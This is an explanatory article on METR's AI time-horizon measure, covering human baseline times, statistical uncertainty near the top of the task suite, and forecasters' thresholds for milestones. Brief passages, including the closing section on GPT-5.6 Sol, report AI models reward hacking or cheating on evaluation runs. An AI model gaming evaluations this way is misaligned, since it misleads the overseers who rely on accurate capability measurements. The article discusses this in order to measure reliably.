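# Extrapolating AI time horizons beyond the longest measured tasks

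## What a time horizon measures and how far the milestones lie beyond it

An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a given probability, where length is the time a skilled person needs to do the task. A system with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025 and has kept a public chart of it since. Nearly all the tasks METR uses come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

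Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that the time horizon of the best systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Forecasters like this trend because its steadiness makes it easy to extrapolate. They choose a task length that would count as a milestone, such as a month of a programmer's work, count the doublings between today's time horizon and that length, and multiply by the doubling time (the calendar time one doubling takes). But very few of the tasks behind the original trend take a person longer than two working days. A working month is ten times that long, and some published milestones are set at one year or three years of work.

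### Why measure AI in human hours

Ordinary test scores are poorly suited to tracking AI progress over time. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes how AI systems usually master a new benchmark soon after its release, and researchers then publish a harder one whose scores can't be compared with the first's. No single test is both easy enough to measure the ability of GPT-2, a 2019 language model that could barely write a coherent paragraph, and hard enough to measure that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model that writes complex programs.

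Kwa and colleagues worked around this by pooling three sets of tasks and measuring every task by how long it takes a person to complete. They credit Ngo with proposing the idea and point to similar concepts in work by Carlsmith and by Cotra.

### Tasks, people and runs

The 2025 paper used 170 tasks. The shortest 66 are single steps in a programmer's work that take 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. Another 97 come from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take from one minute to 30 hours. The remaining seven are eight-hour machine learning problems from RE-Bench.

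Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia is a one-minute task. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes. Writing a script that converts data between two formats, where the programmer has to infer the rules from examples, takes 56 minutes. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster by writing custom code for a graphics processor.

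METR gets the human times by paying people, called baseliners, to do the tasks against the clock. Each timed attempt is called a baseline. The baseliners are professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. METR generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI systems and asks them to work as fast as they can. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so successful attempts of two and eight hours give a human time of four hours. The paper drew on more than 800 baselines and 2,529 hours of work. For tasks with no baseline, including 21 of the HCAST tasks, a researcher estimated the time.

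Then the AI systems attempt the same tasks. Each system consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and keeps it working step by step. Kwa and colleagues ran each system about eight times on each task. METR now uses six runs, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page that hosts the chart. A program scores each run, and METR converts partial scores to pass or fail using a threshold that represents human performance. On RE-Bench, a run passes if it matches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. Reviewers also look for reward hacks, in which a system scores well without doing the task.

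### The success curve

At this point every task has a human time, and every system has a success rate on every task. Success falls as the tasks get longer, with plenty of scatter. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results by logistic regression:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the system completes a task and $t$ is the task's human time. The regression fits $h$ and $\beta$ separately for each system. When $t$ equals $h$, the logarithms cancel and $p$ is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The slope $\beta$ sets how fast $p$ falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses logarithms, only ratios of times matter, so going from one hour to two lowers the argument of $\sigma$ by as much as going from one week to two.

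For example, METR originally put the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at about 2 hours 17 minutes (137 minutes) and its 80% time horizon at 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong (tdo, 2025). These two values determine the whole curve. An 80% chance of success at 25 minutes requires $\beta(\log 137 - \log 25) = \log 4$, so $\beta$ is about 0.81. With that value, the formula gives GPT-5 about a 66% chance on a one-hour task and a bit over a 25% chance on an eight-hour one.

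The 80% time horizon is read from the same curve as the 50% horizon but is much shorter. GPT-5's two values differ by a factor of 5.5, and Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons across the models in their 2025 paper. The two horizons grew at nearly the same pace, with doubling times of 204 and 207 days, so the choice between them hardly affects the slope of the trend but greatly affects its level. To measure a 99% horizon, METR would need many more tasks, most of them very short.

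The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the chance of success can differ widely from one task to another. METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, which is around GPT-5's time horizon, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who reruns the system after a failure will therefore often get another failure.

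The S-shaped curve is a convenient choice. The LessWrong post *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* notes that there is no known strong theoretical reason for it to be logistic. The post cites an analysis by Alexander Barry in which the logistic predicted held-out data at least as well as the alternatives, although other reasonable curves gave substantially different time horizons. Kwa and colleagues call their fit "fairly good" and note a jump in success rates at the one-minute mark, where one set of tasks ends and another begins.

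### What the hours refer to

The hours in a time horizon measure how hard a task is. A time horizon of eight hours does not mean, as people often assume, that the system can work unattended for eight hours. AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an "eight-hour task" may take one of them far less than eight hours.

These hours are also how long the task takes a newcomer. The baseliners know the field but have never seen the project, and METR compares them to a new hire or a freelance contractor. Someone who had worked on the same code for two years would often need much less time.

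Finally, the hours belong to one coherent piece of work. A thousand one-hour maths problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them in parallel in an hour. METR has in mind something more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes a new problem that only makes sense to someone who remembers what they tried before. For the long milestones, this means that a system that can close forty unrelated four-hour tickets, a month's work for an engineer, has not shown a time horizon of a month.

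### The TH1.1 suite

METR compares people and AI systems on a fixed set of tasks called a task suite. The January 2026 version, TH1.1, has 228 tasks. To build it, METR added 73 HCAST tasks to the original 170, removed 15, and revised the description or human time of 53 tasks. The removals and revisions mostly dealt with confusing descriptions, faulty scoring, or tasks that were easy to game.

The new suite has more than twice as many long tasks as the old one, but there still aren't many:

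| Human time | Tasks in TH1.1 |
|---|---|
| Under 8 hours | 197 |
| 8 to 16 hours | 26 |
| 16 hours or more | 5 |

The last row comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which relays a report by the news site The Decoder. METR itself counts 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Only 5 of them have a measured human time, and the rest rely on estimates. The two counts of five may cover different tasks.

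Changing the task suite can noticeably shift a model's measured time horizon. GPT-5's 50% time horizon rose 55%, from 138 minutes on the old tasks to 214 minutes on the new ones.

The small number at the bottom of the table limits the measurement. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that METR needs both tasks a system can do and tasks it can't, to bound its ability from both sides. Once a system solves many of the hardest tasks, the suite can no longer bound its ability from above and is saturated. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described TH1.1 as nearly saturated. In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, to the chart with a time horizon of "at least 16 hours" and a very wide interval (8.5 to 55 hours). It also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on this suite. So 16 hours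 is a fair working limit for the measured range of TH1.1, the span of human times with enough tasks to estimate success rates.

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported METR's results on longer tasks, called TH2, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. These tasks would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

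### Where forecasters have put their thresholds

A threshold is the time horizon at which a forecaster counts a milestone as reached. The first well-known threshold was one month, used by Kwa and colleagues in the paper that introduced the measure. They extended their trend and estimated that AI systems would reach it between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Reaching it means succeeding 50% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled newcomer 167 hours, which is a working year of 2,000 hours divided by twelve. They call this a naive extrapolation. If the results carry over from their test tasks to real software work, they claim only that AI systems could automate "many" of the software tasks that take people a month.

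The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote *AI 2027*, sets a considerably higher milestone. *AI 2027* is a 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress in which a key step is a "superhuman coder". Naam, a critic of such forecasts, writes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the group expects AI systems to complete tasks that take people years. "Years" is his paraphrase and is imprecise, since two years and ten years differ by a factor of five. His own comparison with *AI 2027* uses an 80% success rate.

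The 80% success rate is easy to overlook, which can make a comparison misleading. In the LessWrong thread where tdo posted the GPT-5 values, one commenter read a time horizon of four hours for the end of 2025 off the steeper of the scenario's projected lines. That line is for 80% success, and GPT-5's 80% value was 25 minutes, which is short by a factor of almost ten. The commenter took this as strong evidence against the steeper line. Using GPT-5's 50% value of 137 minutes by mistake would have made the shortfall less than a factor of two.

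The group's later forecasts give a more exact threshold for a milestone called the Automated Coder. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines it as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This definition doesn't specify a time horizon, so each forecaster has to guess what horizon on METR's chart a system would have when the milestone is first reached. Daniel Kokotajlo's median guess was an 80% time horizon of three years until April 2026, when he cut it to one year.

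His stated reason was "the impressiveness of Opus 4.6", an Anthropic model from February 2026 with a measured 50% time horizon of about 12 hours. That is a reasonable thing to react to, but he used his impression of a system with a horizon of hours to revise a requirement stated in years. No one had seen a system with a one-year horizon replace a team of engineers. The revision also makes the threshold depend on how accurately current models are measured. If TH1.1 understated what Opus 4.6 could do, the model would seem surprisingly capable for its measured time horizon, and a forecaster would sensibly lower the threshold.

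The group has since come to doubt the whole translation. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say that one of the "huge weaknesses" of their earlier method is that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. There may be no finite one, because a company might keep its engineers as long as they beat the AI at some length of project, however long. The system that finally replaced them would then have no length at which its success rate fell below 80%, and so no finite 80% time horizon. The August update turns to two other measures, the speedup that AI gives to programmers at AI companies, which the group prefers, and revenue.

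By November the headline milestone had also changed. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast when there will be a Superhuman AI Researcher. That milestone is reached roughly when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They start from an estimate of how much AI already speeds up AI progress, so their forecast has no task length to compare with METR's month.

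That leaves these thresholds on METR's scale:

| Threshold | Success rate | Kind of work | Whose working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month, or 167 hours (Kwa and colleagues, 2025) | 50% | Software tasks with automatic scoring | A skilled newcomer to the project |
| "Years" (*AI 2027*, as Naam describes it) | 80% | Coding and AI research | Not specified in his description |
| Three years, cut to one in April 2026 (Daniel Kokotajlo, in Kokotajlo and colleagues) | 80% | All software engineering at an AI company, judged by METR's coding tasks | A skilled newcomer, because the scale is METR's |

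The milestone in the bottom row doesn't match the scale. It is about a company replacing its own engineers, who know their code thoroughly, but the scale is based on the hours needed by people who have never seen that code.

### Counting the doublings

If the current time horizon is $h$ and the threshold is $T$, the number of doublings between them is

$$n = \log_2\!\left(\frac{T}{h}\right)$$

An illustrative time horizon of 16 hours would have to double about 3.4 times to reach a work-month of 167 hours. It would take about 7.0 doublings to reach a work-year of 2,000 hours, and a little over 8.5 to reach three work-years, or 6,000 hours.

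Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, gives a more recent figure than 16 hours, citing a report by The Information that the newest models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks of about a work week. This claim is second-hand, but if it is right and a week means 40 hours, every count of doublings above drops by 1.3. The advantage of 16 hours as a fixed starting point is that it is right at the edge of what TH1.1 could measure.

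Going from a month to a year takes 3.6 doublings, slightly more than going from two working days to a month. Going from one year to three takes only 1.6, so Kokotajlo's cut from three years to one reduced the doublings needed by less than a fifth. Each factor of two is one doubling, so a forecaster who puts the current time horizon at half its true value makes the same error in $n$ as one who sets the threshold twice as high as it should be.

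The longest HCAST tasks in the 2025 paper take people 30 hours, so a handful of tasks cover the first 0.9 of the 3.4 doublings to the work-month. The other 2.5 lie beyond the longest tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes a forecast that spanned a similar number of doublings. In January 2026 the leading model had a 50% time horizon of about five hours, and she guessed 24 hours for the end of the year, which is 2.3 doublings. In February Opus 4.6 had a measured horizon of around 12 hours, which covered more than half of those doublings. She doesn't take the 12 hours literally because the top of the scale is so noisy, but she concluded that her forecast had been much too conservative.

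The counts of 3.4, 7.0 and 8.5 also assume that the start and the threshold use the same success rate, and in practice they often don't. The "at least 16 hours" for Mythos Preview is a 50% figure, while Kokotajlo's threshold is for 80%. If the 80% time horizon is a fifth of the 50% one, in line with the 2025 paper, the start drops to 3.2 hours and every distance grows by 2.3 doublings:

| Threshold | Doublings from 16 hours | Doublings from 3.2 hours |
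|---|---|---|
| Work-month (167 hours) | 3.38 | 5.71 |
| Work-year (2,000 hours) | 6.97 | 9.29 |
| Three work-years (6,000 hours) | 8.55 | 10.87 |

The right-hand column applies to Kokotajlo's one-year requirement. With a 50% time horizon of 16 hours, his milestone is more than nine doublings away.

### How far apart two "months" can be

Suppose a manager at a software company announces that AI will soon handle month-long projects. She means that AI will produce good results four times out of five on projects that would take one of her own engineers a month. Kwa and colleagues also wrote about month-long tasks, but they may not mean the same thing by a month.

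The success rate alone is worth 2.0 to 2.6 doublings, since 80% time horizons are four to six times shorter than 50% ones.

Who does the month of work can matter even more. Kwa and colleagues gave a small set of issues from METR's own code to both contractors and the code's maintainers, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. The AI systems' performance was consistent with the contractors' times but worse than the maintainers' times would have predicted. At that ratio, a month of work by the manager's engineers equals 5 to 18 months on METR's scale, which adds another 2.3 to 4.2 doublings.

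Adding both to the 3.4 doublings for METR's month puts the manager's month between 7.7 and 10.1 doublings beyond a measured 50% horizon of 16 hours. That is farther than a full work-year on METR's terms. The high end is probably too high, because the ratio of 5 to 18 comes from individual issues, and a contractor who spends a month in a code base will stop being a newcomer at some point. But even if familiarity made no difference over a month, the success rate would still put the two months at least two doublings apart.

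The distance to a one-month time horizon also depends on how a month is counted and what kind of work is measured. A forecaster who uses the 720 hours in a 30-day calendar month instead of the 167 in a work-month adds 2.1 doublings by accident. The kind of work could matter more than everything else. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, and each order of magnitude equals 3.3 doublings, about the distance from 16 hours to a work-month.

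## Timing people on long tasks

Every distance in the last section depends on METR's human times being about right. If skilled people need twice as long as METR has recorded for each task, every time horizon on the chart should be twice as long, and the work-month is one doubling closer. The recorded times for short tasks mostly come from timing people as they worked, while those for tasks of a day or more mostly come from experts' estimates.

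### How a task gets its human time

METR found its baseliners mainly through its staff's professional networks. Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, a critique of the whole method, reports that 140 people made 563 attempts, or about four each, at tasks in HCAST, the collection that supplies most of the tasks longer than a minute. METR paid the baseliners $50 to $100 an hour, plus bonuses for finishing successfully and quickly.

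To time its tasks, METR looks for people with reasonable expertise in the field each task comes from. David Rein, a METR researcher who led the work on HCAST, explains why in AXRP's podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). Most people picked at random would never do this kind of work, so their times would be a poor guide to how long it takes in practice.

On an HCAST task, the person being timed, called a baseliner, gets the instructions and a target score. METR counts the attempt as a success if it reaches that score, and later holds AI systems to the same one. METR calculates the task's human time from successful attempts only. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's data, puts the typical number of attempts at about four per task. For RE-Bench tasks, METR sets the human time at eight hours instead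 of measuring it.

Rein says METR uses the geometric mean because some people take much longer than others, and an ordinary average would give the slowest person too much weight. In the earlier example, where the attempts took two and eight hours, an ordinary average would give five hours instead of four, a 25% difference. Thomas Kwa, who co-led the 2025 paper, says in a note for METR that switching to ordinary averages would make roughly the same difference across METR's tasks.

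### When too few people succeed

When METR has no timed attempts at a task, or too few successful ones to trust, it uses an expert's estimate of how long the task takes a human. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the 228 tasks in TH1.1 (about 66) rely on such an estimate. In the 2025 paper, the share was 12%.

Rein describes one task for which he believes the human completion time was only estimated. The task is to find two inputs with the same fingerprint under a modified version of MD5, an old algorithm that turns any input into a short fingerprint. A person has to know which published attacks might work and then adapt one. How long this takes depends heavily on what the person already knows, so I expect two experts' estimates to differ a lot.

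Human completion times are estimated rather than measured for about one in five tasks under eight hours, and for 26 of the 31 longer ones. METR had measured times for 6 of the 14 long tasks in its original suite, so the update added long tasks but reduced the number with measured times to 5. Cost is a large part of the reason so few have been measured. *We’re actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that two baselines on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars.

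METR's January 2026 update revised its human times for 26 tasks. But when METR fits the success curve, it uses a single time for each task, whether it comes from four timed people or one expert's judgement.

### Few attempts, and people who differ

In November 2026 the pseudonymous LessWrong user ErnestScribbler tested how much this matters. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reruns METR's analysis without assuming that the human times are exact. It accounts for the small number of attempts per task, the failed attempts, and the guesswork on tasks where nobody succeeded, and carries this uncertainty through to the time horizons and the doubling time. ErnestScribbler says AI wrote practically all of the code, which is public.

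Including the uncertainty in human times widened the confidence intervals on models' time horizons by 14%. The increase is modest partly because the small number of tasks already makes the intervals wide.

The result is more worrying if the errors are all in the same direction. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This follows almost directly from the size of the spread, because multiplying every human time by some number multiplies every horizon by the same number. With an error that large, a measured horizon of 16 hours could really be 7 hours or 37, which is 1.2 doublings each way. Nobody has shown that METR's times are off by this much, so it is better to read the 2.3 as a stress test than as an estimate of the error.

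If people's times on a task typically differ from the average by a factor of 2.3, an estimate based on one successful attempt will typically be off by that factor too. With three successes, the typical error falls to a factor of about 1.6. These errors are equally likely in either direction, so METR will overestimate the length of some tasks and underestimate others.

### What happens to failed attempts

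People often fail METR's longer tasks. Kwa and colleagues report that 286 of 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded, compared with 236 of 249 attempts at the single-step tasks that take seconds. Leaving out the failures therefore removes about half of the data on HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, but only about 5% of the data on the single-step tasks.

Suppose four people try a task. Two finish, in 20 and 30 hours, and two give up after 40 hours. METR's method takes the geometric mean of the two successful times, $\sqrt{20 \times 30}$, or about 24.5 hours. But the two who gave up would have needed more than 40 hours, so the median time for all four is more than 30 hours.

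Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, can include the failures. It would count each of the two people who gave up as needing more than 40 hours. Fitting a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) to these four people gives a median of about 38 hours, roughly one and a half times METR's figure. Even 38 hours is too low if the people who gave up were further from a solution than others would have been at the same point.

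Dropping failures therefore makes both tasks and AI time horizons look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failures raises horizons by 28 to 47%, or 0.36 to 0.56 doublings.

METR knows about this bias. Kwa writes that survival analysis would increase the measured task lengths, but that METR left failures out because baseliners often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. Rein thinks the failures contain information about difficulty, but that METR would need more people per task to use it well.

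How much a failed attempt matters depends on when it ends. If someone misreads the instructions and submits a wrong answer after three hours, METR learns almost nothing about a 25-hour task. But a person who works on that task for 40 hours without solving it has shown that they need more than 40 hours, even if they stopped only because they were bored.

Baseliners may also have had a good financial reason to give up. By Witkin's account, the bonus for a successful attempt was half the hourly rate multiplied by the average time all baseliners spent on the task. Someone who earns $80 an hour and is stuck on a task with an average of 20 hours would get an $800 bonus for finishing it. If they expect to need another 30 hours, they could instead finish three ten-hour tasks in that time and collect $1,200 in bonuses, with the same hourly pay. People who stay to the end will tend to be those already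 close to finishing, so the recorded time for the long task will be too short.

According to the LessWrong post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, METR has played down its data on how often people succeed because its baseliners had little incentive to complete long tasks. The post argues for using the data anyway. It proposes measuring the longest task length at which an AI system is still more reliable than the baseliners, and finds that this length doubles every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. But if people gave up on long tasks because of the pay, the measured human success rate falls too quickly with task length and AI systems appear to overtake people too early, so the 1.9-month doubling time could be largely a result of how METR paid its baseliners.

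### Who the baseliners are

Witkin thinks the human times are the weakest part of METR's work. He divides the 286 successful attempts by the 97 HCAST tasks in the 2025 paper and gets about three per task, probably fewer on the hard ones. The average is closer to 3.5 if we leave out the tasks without baselines and count RE-Bench. The people who made these attempts all came from much the same social network. Witkin argues that nobody can generalise from such a small and biased sample to software engineers as a whole.

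He also objects to hourly pay, since baseliners earn more by taking longer. This would make both the recorded times and the AI time horizons too long, the opposite of what happens when people give up. The bonuses partly offset this. The fastest successful person on a task received a further bonus of the full hourly rate multiplied by the average time. At $80 an hour and an average of ten hours, being fastest would earn an extra $800, while working another hour would earn $80. Anyone with a real chance of being fastest had a strong reason to hurry, but someone who had already fallen behind could still earn more by working longer.

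Kwa's note doesn't mention Witkin but addresses some of the same points. He agrees that the choice of people matters and says that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than METR's baseliners. He estimates that different conventions for human times could change time horizons by more than a factor of 1.25. He thinks METR's choices were reasonable and that applying them consistently mattered most.

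METR has good evidence that the small number of attempts matters little. Kwa and colleagues multiplied every task's human time by a random factor, based on how much baseliners' times vary, and repeated this 10,000 times. This had little effect on the date at which their trend reached a one-month time horizon. But the test can't rule out a bias that all the baseliners share. If everyone in METR's network is 50% faster than the typical professional, the errors won't cancel out, and adding independent noise to each task won't reveal them.

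A shared bias of this kind changes all time horizons by the same factor and doesn't affect the doubling time. Witkin's criticism of the sample therefore weakens a claim that some model has a 16-hour horizon much more than it weakens the claim that horizons double every few months. Forecasters need both the horizon and the doubling time, so even a consistent bias affects their forecasts.

Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, raises a different worry about timing only people who can do the task. Multiplying two two-digit numbers by hand takes a couple of minutes, and solving a simple differential equation may take someone who knows how just as long, even though it seems harder. Rein replies that METR wants to factor expertise out. AI systems can already solve olympiad problems that very few people can, but they fail at mundane jobs with many steps. He hopes human time comes closer to counting the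 steps, though he calls this speculative. METR hasn't fully separated expertise from the number of steps, since Rein says the MD5 task requires a lot of expertise relative to its number of steps.

Baseliners lack the context that regular employees have, which lengthens the recorded times. On METR's own code, this made contractors 5 to 18 times slower than maintainers. A time horizon therefore overstates how much of a regular employee's work the AI could do.

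Finally, the stronger baseliners may have worked on the harder tasks, as would naturally happen if people were matched to tasks by expertise. The recorded times for hard tasks would then be too short compared with those for easy tasks, because faster people set them. Of all the problems considered in the reanalysis, ErnestScribbler singles out this one as able to change the doubling time, but couldn't test for it and has asked METR for the data.

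### Errors that grow with task length

Random errors in human times barely affect the trend. METR tests models on largely the same tasks, so an error in one task's human time shifts the horizons of old and new models alike if the task's length is close to both horizons. Otherwise, errors in opposite directions tend to cancel. Task lengths also span a factor of roughly 10,000, or more than 13 doublings, so a typical error of a factor of 1.6 on a single task is small by comparison. In every variation ErnestScribbler tried, the doubling time changed by less than 10%.

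Random timing errors make the longest tasks look slightly longer, on average, than they are, because the tasks with the longest recorded times include disproportionately many where the baseliners happened to be slow. If task lengths are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over a 10,000-fold range, and the typical error is a factor of 1.6, this inflates the measured growth rate by about 3%.

An error that grows with task length is more serious. Let $t$ be the recorded human time of a task and $t^*$ its true human time, and suppose that

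$$t^* = c\,t^{\,g}$$

where $c$ and $g$ are constants. A model with a recorded time horizon of $h$ then has a true horizon of $h^* = c\,h^{\,g}$. Taking logarithms gives

$$\log_2 h^* = \log_2 c + g\,\log_2 h$$

Each time the recorded horizon doubles, the true horizon grows by $g$ doublings, so the true growth rate is the measured growth rate multiplied by $g$. The constant $c$ shifts the whole trend up or down without changing its slope, so a bias shared equally across all tasks doesn't affect the doubling time.

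If $g$ is above 1, METR has underestimated long tasks relative to short ones and AI is progressing faster than the chart shows. If $g$ is below 1, progress is slower. The size of $g$ depends on how quickly the error builds up. Here are some examples in which the recorded times are right at one length and wrong by a factor of two at 16 hours:

| Recorded times are right at | A recorded 16-hour task really takes | $g$ |
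|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 32 hours | 1.10 |
| 1 minute | 8 hours | 0.90 |
| 1 hour | 32 hours | 1.25 |
| 1 hour | 8 hours | 0.75 |

Kwa argues that even errors that depend on task length wouldn't change the doubling time much, because the tasks span such a wide range of lengths. He is right about the long-run trend. One minute to 16 hours is ten doublings, so an error that grows to a factor of two over that range changes the growth rate by only 10%.

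But his colleague Tom Cunningham has pointed out that most of the longer tasks have no baselines. If METR systematically over- or underestimates their lengths, it could be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025. This is the case in the table where the task times are accurate at one hour. Only four doublings separate one hour from 16 hours, so the same twofold error by 16 hours changes the growth rate over that range by 25%. The recent models, whose trend forecasters most want to extend, are in that range.

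Something similar may already have happened on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming issues whose human times are annotators' estimates. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of around 70 days on it, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. They also found that the annotators underestimated how long METR's contractors need, especially for the easiest issues. This makes the weaker models' measured horizons too short and the measured growth since then too fast. Kwa and colleagues offer this only as a possible explanation for the shorter doubling time, but if it explained the whole difference, $g$ would be about 0.49.

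It also weakens one defence of METR's trend, that other benchmarks show a similar pattern. In a comment published by Transformer, which also ran his critique, Witkin objects that many of the human times on those benchmarks are annotators' guesses too. He adds that the benchmarks share METR's problems with realism and that AI companies train heavily for all of them, so he doesn't count their agreement as independent evidence.

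An error that grows with task length distorts a forecast's estimates of both the current horizon and how fast it grows. In the running example, the recorded horizon is 16 hours and the human times are right at one hour. If recorded 16-hour tasks really take 32 hours, the work-month is 2.4 doublings away instead of 3.4. If the same error continues at greater lengths, horizons will also grow 1.25 times as fast as measured, so they will reach the work-month in the time of 1.9 measured doublings. If recorded 16-hour tasks really take 8 hours, the work-month is 4.4 doublings away, and reaching it will take as long as 5.8 measured doublings if that error continues.

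So a factor-of-two error in the lengths of the longest tasks, in one direction or the other, changes the wait for a one-month horizon by a factor of three. Leaving out failed attempts and having stronger baseliners on harder tasks would both make long tasks look shorter than they are, which suggests the shorter wait. But these biases directly affect only measured times, and 26 of the 31 longest tasks have expert estimates instead. For those, the direction of the error depends on whether METR's experts tend to guess too high or too low, and five measured times are too few to tell.

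## Reading a model's current horizon at the top of the task range

Even with perfect human times, METR would struggle to measure the best models, because they have nearly saturated TH1.1. The suite has five tasks of 16 hours or more and none longer than 30 hours. When a model solves most of them, METR can tell that its horizon is long but has almost no data for estimating how long.

### What five tasks can show

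A model that solves three of five independent 16-hour tasks has an observed success rate of 60%, but its true rate could be much lower or higher. A model with a true rate of 15% would solve three or more about 2.5% of the time, and one with a true rate of 95% would solve three or fewer about 2.5% of the time. The 95% interval for the true rate therefore runs from roughly 15% to 95%.

On METR's success curve, with a slope of 0.8 (close to GPT-5's), a 15% success rate at 16 hours means a time horizon of about 1.8 hours, and a 95% rate means around 600 hours. METR has plenty of tasks around four hours long, and a model with a 1.8-hour horizon would fail most of them, so these tasks quickly rule out the low end. To rule out the high end in the same way, METR would need tasks of 50 or 200 hours that the model fails.

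If the model solves all five, the interval for its success rate is 48% to 100%. That result doesn't show that the rate has started to fall.

Five tasks at six runs each give 30 runs. If those runs were independent, 18 successes would narrow the interval to about 41% to 77%. But runs of the same task tend to end the same way. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites a count by Nguyen and Fithian in which all of a model's runs on a task had the same outcome 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. METR learns most of what it learns about a task from the first run or two, and only more tasks would narrow the interval much.

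### How METR calculates its intervals

METR calculates the interval with a bootstrap, which estimates how much a result depends on the particular tasks in the sample by drawing new samples from the original one. The tasks in TH1.1 belong to about 80 families of 1 to 20 similar tasks. METR draws families at random with replacement, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks. It fits the success curve to this new sample, records the time horizon, and repeats this many times. The interval is the middle 95% of the recorded horizons.

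METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size so that large families don't dominate the fit. A family of 16 tasks therefore has four times the total weight of a family with one task.

A given family is missing from about 37% of the new samples. Suppose a strong model's only failures on the longest tasks are in three families. About 5% of samples will miss all three, and in those samples the model seems to have no trouble at any length, so the fitted curve doesn't fall to 50% until far beyond the longest task. The upper end of a 95% interval is the value that 2.5% of samples exceed, so this 5% is enough to set it.

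Adding longer tasks makes horizon estimates more precise, but only until a model solves those tasks too. METR (2026) reported that the new tasks in TH1.1 made the intervals for recent models significantly tighter. A model solved the new tasks about a month later.

### Three models near the ceiling

Lee reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours around Claude Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon of 12 hours. The interval extends further above the estimate (2.5 doublings) than below it (1.3 doublings) because METR has many tasks that Opus 4.6 solves and few that it fails.

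Twelve hours is twice the estimate for the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. Lee points out that nobody could tell whether this jump was real or a statistical artefact. METR's David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

The comparison between Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 is more reliable than either model's horizon alone, because both models attempted the same tasks. If the suite happens to contain unusually easy long tasks, both horizons are too high. METR calculates each model's interval separately, so comparing the intervals ignores this shared error. Opus 4.6's interval extends down to 5 hours, below GPT-5.2's estimate of about 6, but that doesn't mean Opus 4.6 might be the weaker model.

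The interval around the "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview is narrower, with an upper end (55 hours) 6.5 times its lower end (8.5 hours), compared with 13 times for Opus 4.6. A narrower interval doesn't necessarily mean a better measurement, because the bootstrap only resamples tasks METR already has. For the model that solved all five tasks, every resample would also contain five successes, so the bootstrap would put the success rate at exactly 100%, even though rates down to 48% fit the data. A bootstrap interval can therefore shrink near the top of the task range as the measurement gets worse, as may have happened with Mythos Preview. METR's notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable is a better guide than the interval's 55-hour upper end.

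GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from mid-2026, has a time horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scores the runs in which the model cheated. The highest value is at least 24 times the lowest, or 4.6 doublings.

A small amount of cheating can produce a gap this large. Suppose a model honestly solves two of five 16-hour tasks, fails one, and cheats on two. Its success rate is 40% if the cheating counts as failure, 67% if those two tasks are left out, and 80% if they count as solved. With a slope of 0.8, the same five attempts give horizons of 9.6, 38 and 91 hours, respectively.

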